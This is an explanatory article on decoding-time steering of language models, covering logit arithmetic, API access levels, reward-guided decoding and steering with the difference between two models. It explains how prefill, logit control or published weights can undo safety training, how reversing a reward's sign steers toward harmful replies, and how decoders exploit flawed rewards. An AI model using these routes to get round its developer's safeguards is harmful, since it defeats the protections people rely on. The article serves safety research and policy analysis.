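# Steering language models at decoding time: how exposed logits and weights serve both safety and misuse

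## How a model picks its next token, and what outsiders can be given

Decoding-time steering changes a language model's output while the model writes, by altering the probabilities of its next words without retraining or otherwise changing the model. The arithmetic is often little more than addition. Developers and researchers use steering to keep text on topic or in a fixed format, and to make a model safer. Other people can use the same arithmetic to get text that the developer trained the model to withhold. The outcome depends on who does the steering and how much of the model's workings that person can see or change.

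### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit; a higher logit means a likelier next token. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit z and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

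p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from after "I would like a cup of": "tea" with a logit of 2, "coffee" with 1 and "water" with 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we add 2 to the logit of "water", its exponential rises to 7.39, matching that of "tea", and the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The probability of "tea" falls even though its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to one. The ratio between "tea" and "coffee" stays the same. In general, adding an amount b to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(b), here about 7.4. Most decoding-time steering methods add numbers to logits in this way, and they differ mainly in where those numbers come from.

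Programmers usually handle probabilities as their natural logarithms, or log-probabilities. In the first version of the example these are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A log-probability near zero means the token is almost certain. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus an amount that is the same for every token, so the gaps between log-probabilities equal the gaps between logits. The complete list of log-probabilities therefore contains everything in the logits that matters for steering.

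Once the model has produced the probabilities, a separate program, the decoder, chooses a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model, repeating this until the reply is complete. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways of choosing. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which can make the text repeat itself. Plain sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which occasionally produces incoherent text. Most decoders fall between these two. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a chosen number before the softmax. At 0.5, the three drinks have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 2 they have about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least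 a chosen total, so a setting of 0.9 would keep "tea" and "coffee" and drop "water".

These settings flatten, sharpen or cut off the model's ranking without changing its order, so none of them can put "water" ahead of "tea". Adding a number to a single logit can reverse that order. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so an early reversal can change the rest of the reply.

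### What alignment training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an aligned model through a second stage of training, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes as a mix of training on worked example answers and learning from human preferences. The aligned model follows instructions and refuses requests that break its developer's rules.

The second stage greatly reduces how often a model produces harmful text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested base and aligned versions of two open models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the replies. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the aligned version to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. The aligned Llama model opened its replies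 with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

An aligned model may differ surprisingly little from its base model in the tokens it picks. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same text so far and checked how it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and those were mostly words of style, caution and refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In an example about dogs, the two models agreed on the tokens for the answer, "Chihuahua", and for the facts about the breed's size.

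The base model was always given an opening that the aligned model had written, so the figures show how it continues aligned text, not what it would write alone. This limitation also suggests that much of the difference between the models lies in the first few tokens, and Lin and colleagues did find that the two models' probabilities grew closer as the replies went on. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the comparison on models trained for reasoning and finds proportions similar to those for the 2023 chat models. In one case, the base model ranked 78.9% of tokens first and 5.5% outside its top three.

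Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the same change as a narrowing of choice. Their "branching factor" is the exponential of the average entropy, which is effectively the number of plausible next tokens. For the three drinks it is about 2.3. Alignment training cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of a reply sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. When the researchers gave a base model a short opening in the style of an aligned model, its branching factor also dropped quickly. They hypothesize that alignment steers a model onto paths that the base model already contained.

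*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), by contrast, compares a Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned Llama 3 and finds that safety training shifts probabilities across the entire vocabulary, including harmless words of style and structure. It also finds that the training is incomplete, with many tokens still more likely under the base model, especially when the prompt is harmful. Some of the difference may come from the change of version. The two accounts are compatible in any case, because a shift can affect every token slightly and still change the top choice at only a few positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) works on that assumption and picks out as "safety tokens" those where the aligned and base models' probabilities differ most on harmful questions.

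This training lowers the probability of the tokens that would begin a harmful answer, but the knowledge behind that answer can stay in the weights. Softmax probabilities never reach exactly zero, so a harmful answer remains possible, though very unlikely. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) cites studies in which common safety training hid dangerous knowledge with minimal changes to the weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats a description of such training as a suppressive "wrapper" over existing capabilities.

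Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats removing a model's knowledge separately, calling it capability suppression. It notes that researchers dispute whether current "unlearning" methods, which try to edit knowledge out of a finished model, really remove it. Filtering the training data seems more robust. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats. If a model never learned something, changing its token probabilities can recover little of it, although an outside tool such as a search engine may still supply the missing information.

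### The levels of access

Whether outsiders can do this rearranging depends on what access the developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines three broad terms that auditors commonly use. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set by training). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a finer scale, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code, but ordinary use through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests) is a single step on it. The differences within that step matter a great deal for steering.

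| Level | What it lets the outsider change | What it lets the outsider read | Who runs the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The prompt | The reply | Provider |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p | The reply | Provider |
| Prefill | The opening of the reply | The reply | Provider |
| Output constraints | Which tokens the decoder may choose | The reply | Provider |
| Logit bias | The logits of chosen tokens | The reply | Provider |
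| Top few log-probabilities | Nothing more | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Provider |
| Full distribution | The choice of each token | Probabilities of all tokens | Outsider, if the API accepts the chosen token back |
| Weights | Anything | Anything | Outsider |

The order is only roughly one of increasing power, because reading the model's distribution and changing it are separate abilities. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes returned token probabilities as "read access" to the distribution and logit bias as "write access", and notes that a provider can grant either without the other.

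People can do most of what they want from a language model with text only, such as asking questions and building products on the answers. Text-only access also doesn't fully hide the probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which aims to tell whether a given model wrote a given text, estimates them by sending the same context many times and counting how often each token comes next. A hundred requests would put "water" at 9%, give or take 3 percentage points. The method can't usefully estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million token on any ordinary budget.

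Programmers can use sampling settings to get consistent output when extracting data and varied output when collecting ideas. These settings affect aligned models less than one might expect because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the models' output distributions are already narrow, so there are few plausible continuations to exclude.

Prefill lets the user write the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues quote Anthropic's reason for offering it in Claude, "better steerability". A developer who wants a table can type the header row, and one who wants the answer in French can begin it in French. The provider still runs the decoder, but the user chooses the first tokens, where the studies above found that alignment training has its largest effect.

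Output constraints apply to every token of the reply. A parser, a program that checks text against a formal pattern, rules out each token that would break the pattern, and the decoder chooses among the rest. Companies rely on this when other software has to read the reply. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat interface, describes constraints written as a template for structured data or, for tool inputs, as a grammar that the user writes.

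Logit bias is a setting that lets users perform the "add 2 to water" operation. According to the same page, values can range from −100 to 100, and the provider's software adds them to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change a token's likelihood, while values near the limits should ban the token or force its selection. People mostly use the setting to keep unwanted words out, which takes some care because one word may correspond to several tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized or follows a space. OpenAI also warns that support for such parameters varies between models, especially newer reasoning models.

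The top few log-probabilities can measure a model's confidence. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for Google's developers, Dong (2025) asks a model to label a lukewarm restaurant review and restricts the answer to three labels. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, while "Positive" and "Negative" each come in under 1%. A business can accept answers above, say, 90% and pass close calls to a person. Auditors can use log-probabilities too. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the top tokens of a base model with those of a retrained version to find out what the retraining was for. How well this works depends on how many tokens the API returns, which OpenAI limits to 20. If an API returns only five for each model, the two lists may hardly overlap.

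An outsider who gets the full distribution, with the probability of every token, can ignore the provider's choice, pick a token by any rule (including one that adds a score from another model), and send the longer text back for the next step. The outsider then runs the decoder, while the provider's computers still run the model. Researchers need this access to invent decoding methods, and safety evaluators want it for precision. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with logits or log-probabilities can estimate a model's performance directly instead of relying on repeated sampling. If a dangerous reply depends on one token with a 1 in 100,000 chance, a single request can reveal that token, while sampling would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least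 once. Charnock and colleagues also note that log-probabilities can give away details of a model's architecture. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that common APIs were increasingly withholding next-token distributions, partly for security, and running the decoding algorithms themselves.

Users who have a model's weights can run it without the provider. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines, or adapt the model to a minority language or to legal drafting, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They can also change any logit at any step and generate text without a provider's filter. A provider can withdraw an API setting for everyone the same day, but it cannot take back published weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names this irreversibility, together with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove, as the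 reason misuse of open models concerns every country.

### Dual use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "dual-use" for research and technology that have beneficial applications but that people could also misuse to cause harm. American policy has used the term more narrowly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes a definition from the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. That definition covered large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone "could easily" modify to do so. Because a model could qualify based on what others can turn it into, a refusal that an outsider can switch off would do little to exclude it.

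Discussions of dual use in AI mostly concern requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is harmless from a vaccine researcher but possibly not from someone else, and its wording is the same in both cases, so Wybitul proposes verifying who is asking. Steering raises the same problem with operations instead of questions. An instruction to add 2 to a logit reveals even less about its purpose than the protein question does, and the same operation can push a model towards a refusal or away from one. A provider that runs the decoder can at least see the request and the resulting text together, and block the result.

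Access alone does not determine how much harm follows. The U.S. AI Safety Institute stresses that misuse risk also depends on the malicious actor's motives and resources, and on society's defences. Text-only access already allows jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such attempts still succeed at a high rate. Further access matters to a would-be misuser only if it makes the job easier or more reliable than prompting does, or yields better text. Each method and release should therefore be judged by the lowest level of access that lets an outsider steer a model's probabilities against its developer's intent, by the money, computing power and skill required, and by the quality of the resulting text.

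## Steering a model with a reward score as it writes

Adding 2 to the logit of "water" helps only if someone has already decided that water is the better answer. A reward model automates that decision. It is a separate model that scores text for a quality such as helpfulness or safety, and developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of replies. Most developers use the scores in training, adjusting the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Reward-guided decoding uses the scores while the language model writes, without changing its weights, so a developer can change the goal by switching to a different reward model.

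### The objective and its solution

A decoder that pursued the score alone would return whichever text scored highest, however strange that text was. Researchers therefore set a compromise as the aim: raise the average reward while staying close to the original model. They measure closeness by the KL divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier steering has made each reply, and average this over the replies that the steered model gives. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, state the objective in this form:

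maximise Σ q(y) r(y) − (1/w) Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p(y)]

The sums run over all possible replies y to a prompt. The original model gives reply y with probability p(y), the steered model gives it with probability q(y), and r(y) is its reward. The steering weight w sets the trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. A larger w lets the steered model move further from the original to gain reward.

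Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the solution step by step. The new probabilities must add up to one, so they attach that condition to the objective with a multiplier η. They then differentiate with respect to q(y) and set the result to zero:

r(y) − (1/w)(log[q(y) / p(y)] + 1) + η = 0

It follows that log[q(y) / p(y)] equals w·r(y) plus an amount that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials gives

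q(y) = p(y) · exp(w·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y)·exp(w·r(y)) over all replies. No other distribution does as well. Any alternative falls short of the maximum by 1/w times its KL divergence from this solution, and a KL divergence is never negative.

This is the logit arithmetic of the previous section again, with the reward supplying the number to add, w·r(y).

Suppose a model gives one of three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With a weight of 1, we multiply the probabilities by exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. This gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, with a KL divergence of 0.32, so the objective is 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. Leaving the model alone would give 0.7. Always returning the best reply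 would give only 0.39, because its reward of 2 comes with a divergence of 1.61. If we raise the weight to 2, the probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

### Scoring an unfinished sentence

We can do the whole calculation by hand for three replies, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-token replies, which is too many to score. A decoder has to pick one token at a time, so the choice depends on how much reward each token will eventually lead to. The exact rule multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(w·r) over every way the model might finish the reply after that token. Chittepu and colleagues call this calculation intractable.

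Scoring an unfinished reply is a poor substitute for scoring the complete one, because later words can change its meaning. "You should stop taking your medicine" is dangerous advice if the sentence ends there, but sound advice if it continues "only after talking to your doctor". Reward models are also trained mostly on complete replies, so fragments differ from most of their training data. Researchers have tried several ways to address these problems.

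One way is to wait until the reply is complete. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n full replies, the reward model scores each one, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the model in the example above writes four replies, the chance that they include the best one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, close to the 53% that the exact formula gives at a weight of 1. The method needs only text from the language model, so a customer of any ordinary API can use it. But it can only return replies that the model writes, and a good reply with a 1% chance appears in only 47% of batches of 64.

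A variant called soft best-of-n draws one of the n replies at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(w·r), rather than always returning the highest-scoring one. Geuter and colleagues cite a proof that this approaches the exact solution as n grows.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores fragments anyway. At each step, the decoder appends each of the k most likely next tokens in turn to the text so far, and the reward model scores each result. The decoder then adds w times the score to that token's log-probability. The paper reported an average reward 19.56% higher than with plain greedy decoding. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered reply or declared a tie in 64.33% of comparisons, a generous measure because it counts ties as successes.

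*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead trains a second model, the prefix scorer, to predict from a partial reply how much reward the finished reply will earn. The decoder can use these predictions at every token, or it can work in blocks: sample K continuations of a few tokens each, keep the one with the highest predicted reward, and continue from there. For the same K, the block version generates about as many tokens as best-of-n, but it needs a much smaller K to reach similar rewards.

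Even a perfect prediction of the average reward wouldn't reproduce the exact rule, because the rule averages exp(w·r) rather than r. For example, suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance, so both average 1. At a weight of 1, the exact rule multiplies the first opening's probability by 2.72 and the second's by 4.19, which favors the riskier opening. A scorer that predicts average reward gives both the same score, which may well be what a safety-minded developer wants.

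*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024), short for decoding-time alignment, looks ahead before choosing each token. The language model continues the text from each candidate token, and a reward model or a simple program scores the longer passage. DeAL then chooses the token that maximises its log-probability plus the weighted score of that passage. When prompted for summaries of at most ten words, Falcon-7B-instruct complied 16% of the time without lookahead and 73% with it. Lookahead also improved safety on HarmfulQ, a set of malicious questions. Human annotators judged 43% of replies from the unsteered MPT-7B-instruct harmless. Choosing among finished replies with a harmlessness reward gave 40%, and lookahead with the same reward gave 100%.

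This method slows generation. With ten candidates and a lookahead of 32 tokens, as in one of their experiments, the model writes up to 320 extra tokens for every token it keeps.

An autoregressive reward model avoids both the fragments and the lookahead because it is designed to score text one token at a time. GenARM introduced this approach for text models in 2024, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for models that also read images. The reward model is itself a small language model, and a reply's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the reply's tokens. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raises this sum for the better ones. Decoding then multiplies each token's probability under the main model by its probability under the reward model raised to the power of the weight.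 Each step takes one pass through each model, however large the vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues used a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to steer LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion. They report gains of 8.6% on MMVet, a test of general understanding, and 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for three methods that retrain the main model. Comparing two language models can also produce token-level rewards (see the next section).

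| Method | What the scorer reads | Access to the language model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Finished replies | Text only | n full replies and n scores |
| ARGS | The text so far plus one candidate token | Top k log-probabilities and control of each choice | k scores per token |
| Controlled decoding, by token | The text so far | Next-token probabilities and control of each choice | One scorer call per token, plus training the scorer |
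| Controlled decoding, by block | The text so far plus a short block | Ability to continue a partial reply | K versions of every block, plus training the scorer |
| DeAL | The text so far plus a lookahead | Top k log-probabilities and control of each choice | k lookaheads and k scores per token |
| Autoregressive reward model | The text so far | Full distribution and control of each choice | One pass of a second model per token, plus training it |

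More access to a model hasn't reliably produced better replies. Chittepu and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-3B with several of these methods, using 1,024 test prompts and two scoring models as judges. ARGS, a refinement of ARGS, and token-by-token controlled decoding all made the replies less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. Best-of-n, with 20 samples, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that leave the weights unchanged. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge instead, controlled decoding did much better and ARGS still did badly. Chittepu and colleagues attribute that gap to how the two methods handle partial replies, since controlled decoding learns to predict future reward, while ARGS scores partial replies with a model meant for full ones.

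### Improving on best-of-n

In 2025 and 2026, best-of-n was still the baseline that newer methods tried to outperform, and several of them each address one of its weaknesses. Best-of-n uses the same amount of computation on every part of a reply, requires a large model to generate many replies that are then discarded, and can only choose among replies the model would have written anyway.

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) address the uneven importance of tokens. Their method, AdaSearch, chooses the best of several versions of each block, as in controlled decoding, but tries more versions of the early blocks. With twelve samples for four blocks, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each. They had found that the variance in reward scores between alternative versions of a block fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75%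 by the fourth. A search can therefore gain most at the start of the reply, where Qi and colleagues also found the effects of safety training concentrated.

They compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 on eight models, using the same amount of computation for each method, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies against those of the unsteered model. On HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 89.4% with AdaSearch and 75.4% with best-of-30. AdaSearch's advantage on this test ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points across the eight models. On school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 53.7% with best-of-30 to 77.2% with AdaSearch, while Pythia-6.9B's fell slightly, from 21.7% to 19.1%. Spending more samples on later blocks gave worse results than spreading them evenly, which supports the explanation as well as the method.

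Geuter and colleagues reduce the cost of using a large model. In guided speculative inference, a small model drafts n versions of the next reasoning step and a reward model scores them. Drafts from the small model would normally follow the small model's probabilities, so the method adds a correction to each reward:

adjusted reward = r(y) + (1/w) · log[p_large(y) / p_small(y)]

When the correction is multiplied by w and exponentiated, it replaces the small model's probability with the large model's. Soft best-of-n on the drafts then approximates the solution for the large model. If the chosen draft's adjusted reward falls below a threshold, the large model writes the step itself. The method needs the large model's log-probabilities for text that another model wrote, but the large model can compute these for a whole step in one pass, which is much faster than writing the step.

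Combining Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, with 16 drafts per step, gave an average accuracy of 66.9% on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Soft best-of-n reached 58.5% with the small model alone and 69.4% with the large one. The combination accepted 91.5% of the drafts and completed 0.83 steps a second, against 0.55 for the large model. Across the settings tested, total waiting time fell by up to 28%. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and had a weight of 20, so a reward 0.1 higher multiplied a draft's odds by about 7.4.

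Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to reach replies that the model would rarely write. Their method intervenes only where the next-token probabilities have high entropy, meaning that no token is clearly the most likely. There it calculates the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the score would change if a different token were in that position. It inserts the token with the most promising gradient, lets the model continue to the next uncertain point, and repeats this a few times before keeping the best-scoring version. The method needs the language model's next-token probabilities. It also needs the reward model's weights, because ordinary APIs don't return gradients.

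The gradient method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the start of the reply. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against the unsteered model, 43.1% with ARGS, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with the gradient method. With the gradient method, the model refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 6.0% unsteered and 0.4% with best-of-64, so part of the safety gain over best-of-64 came with extra caution. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the attack's success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. The gradient method took 367 minutes for 100 questions from the long-form test MMLU-Pro, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64 and 1,455 for ARGS. On short replies it was slower than best-of-64, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

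The attack still works a quarter of the time, so much improvement is still needed. The models tested are also small by current standards, mostly between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the gains carry over to the strongest models.

### Adding a safety limit

A single reward has to mix helpfulness and safety in some proportion, and developers usually set that proportion by trial and error. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, calculates it from a stated limit. It uses two scorers, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness. The objective stays the same, with the added condition that the average cost must not exceed a budget τ. The solution has the same form as before, with a new reward in place of the old one:

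r(y) − λ · c(y)

The number λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Suppose that in the earlier example the reply with a reward of 2 also has a harm score of 2, and the other two replies have harm scores of 0. With λ at 0, the harmful reply has a probability of 0.53 and the average harm score is 1.06. If the developer's limit on that average is 0.5, a λ of about 0.61 meets it. The probabilities become roughly 0.29, 0.47 and 0.25, with the harmful reply last, and the middle reply is now the most likely. A larger λ would reduce harm more than the developer asked for and make the replies less helpful.

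λ is easy to find because the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a program can repeatedly halve the search range. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a value near the top of the resulting range. The resampling took about two minutes.

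For Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20, meeting a limit of −4 on the paper's harm scale, where lower is safer, required a penalty weight of 0.6. Tightening the limit to −4.25 raised the weight to 1.7, and tightening it to −4.5 raised it to 17.4. No weight could meet a limit of −5, because selection can only choose among replies the model already writes, and too few of them were that harmless.

With the calibrated harm penalty, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that retrains the model, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, a more compute-intensive form of retraining, beat both. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly differed between best-of-n with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and an excessive one. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings for the two correlated at 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible,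 but it means the evidence for the calibrated penalty rests on scoring models much like those used for steering.

The guarantee holds only for methods that choose among complete replies. For token-by-token methods, the calibrated penalty is only a reasonable guess. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a model can meet it while occasionally writing something very harmful.

### When the reward is wrong

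All of these methods assume that a higher score means a better reply. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and the harder a decoder searches for high scores, the more often it finds replies that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance with best-of-n typically rises at first and then falls as n grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise notes that when the reward is flawed, picking the top-scoring reply can make the problem worse.

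Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies can make the output worse even as its score rises. Suppose 99% of a model's replies are decent and score 1, while 1% are worthless but score 2 because of errors in the reward model. The best-scoring of ten replies is then worthless about 10% of the time, and the best-scoring of a hundred about 63% of the time, although the average score keeps improving. Lin and Zhang observed this pattern with Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro: as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 48, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. The overrated replies could be arguments that read smoothly but reached the wrong answer.

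The KL term in the objective is the first defence against the reward model's mistakes because it keeps the output close to the original model. Best-of-n with a large n effectively abandons this defence. In the same calculation, the exact solution with a weight of 1 gives the worthless replies a probability of 2.7%, and soft best-of-n approaches that figure as it draws more samples. But a rare, excellent reply would also stay at 2.7%, so the KL term also limits the benefit when the reward model scores replies correctly.

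Other methods try to distinguish good replies from those the reward model overrates. Researchers have combined several reward models, hoping that if one overrates a reply, the others won't. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, perhaps because models trained on similar data make the same mistakes. The paper proposes treating a single reward model's scores pessimistically, which doesn't require retraining that model.

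Searching less widely also helps. Lin and Zhang's gradient method compares fewer than ten candidates at a time. As they increased the computing budget, its accuracy kept rising while its reward levelled off. They tested at most eight rounds of refinement, so a longer search might still have the same problem.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by win rate, or how often one reply beats another, instead of the average true reward used in earlier theory. They prefer win rate because people train and test reward models on such comparisons. Best-of-n is still open to reward hacking by this standard, but they propose a simple variant that provably eliminates it without losing statistical efficiency. Their proof concerns win rates, so it gives little information about how bad the losing replies are, and for safety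 a rare disaster may matter more than a frequent small improvement.

### Who picks the reward and the weight

A perfect reward model would solve over-optimisation but could still steer a model towards harmful replies, because r(y) can be any score. Huang and colleagues ran the same decoder on MPT-7B-instruct with different rewards. With a reward model trained on harmlessness, people judged all of its replies to HarmfulQ harmless. With one trained on helpfulness, only 20% were harmless, compared with 43% for the unsteered model. The helpfulness reward wasn't designed to cause harm, but it favoured replies that gave users what they asked for, and the requests in HarmfulQ were harmful. An equal mixture of the two rewards produced 77% harmless replies, and a mixture with twice as much weight on helpfulness produced 43%, the same as the unsteered model.

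Changing the sign of the weight reverses the steering. If we change the weight from 1 to −1 in the first example, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, and the reply that the reward model ranks lowest becomes the most likely. A scorer built to recognise harmful text can therefore steer a model away from harm or towards it, depending on the sign of the weight. A later section reports what happened when researchers tried such reversals.

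When a provider runs the decoder, the provider chooses the reward and how heavily it counts. A customer with text-only access can still use best-of-n to apply a private reward, but only to replies that the provider's model will generate. Someone who controls each token, or holds the model's weights, can choose any reward and count it as heavily as they like. Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that no provider then gave users complete access to the logits, and warned that even limited control, such as logit bias, would give users a way to undo the developer's training at decoding time.

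## Steering a large model with the difference between two others

Building a reward model takes preference data and training, and its scores are least reliable on unfinished text. Two existing language models can steer decoding instead. If one is a tuned version of the other, the difference between their log-probabilities shows which tokens the tuning made more likely. A decoder can add that difference to the logits of a third model, usually a much larger, untuned one.

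### How two models define a reward

The solution in the previous section gives a steered model's probabilities q(y) when we know the original probabilities p(y) and the reward r(y). We can also solve the same equation for the reward:

r(y) = (1/w) · log[q(y) / p(y)] + (1/w) · log Z

The last term is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which reply scores higher. Anyone who has both models can therefore recover the reward, up to a constant, without access to a reward model. In the earlier example, steering moved the probabilities of three replies from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 1.03.

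Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this log-ratio an implicit reward. They point out that it exists for any tuned model, even one trained without reinforcement learning, because every tuned model is the exact solution for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. The implicit reward describes what the training did, which may differ from what the trainers wanted. If training taught a model to flatter its users, flattery gets a high implicit reward.

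A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward comes already divided into a score for each token. Adding these scores to the untuned model's log-probabilities gives back the tuned model exactly, with no lookahead. The useful step, and the risky one, is to add them to a different model:

steered logit = large model's logit + a × (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

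Here a is the steering weight. Suppose a company wants a large model to write more formal emails and has tuned a copy of a small model on formal letters. The next token is either "Hey" or "Dear".

| | "Hey" | "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Small tuned model | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Small untuned model | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference between the small models | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Large model plus the difference | 1.5 | 2.0 |

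The probability of "Hey" falls from about 0.73 to 0.38 with a weight of 1, and to 0.12 with a weight of 2. Any tendency the two small models share cancels out in the subtraction, so if both raised the logit of "Hey" by another 3 points, the result would be the same.

### Experts, anti-experts and amateurs

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this rule in *DExperts* to make text less toxic. They tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 toxic ones. They steered GPT-2 Large with the difference between the two, at a weight of 2. The model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and an automatic classifier flagged the toxic ones. Steering cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 12.8%. With the smallest experts the share was 11.8%, slightly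 lower than with the largest.

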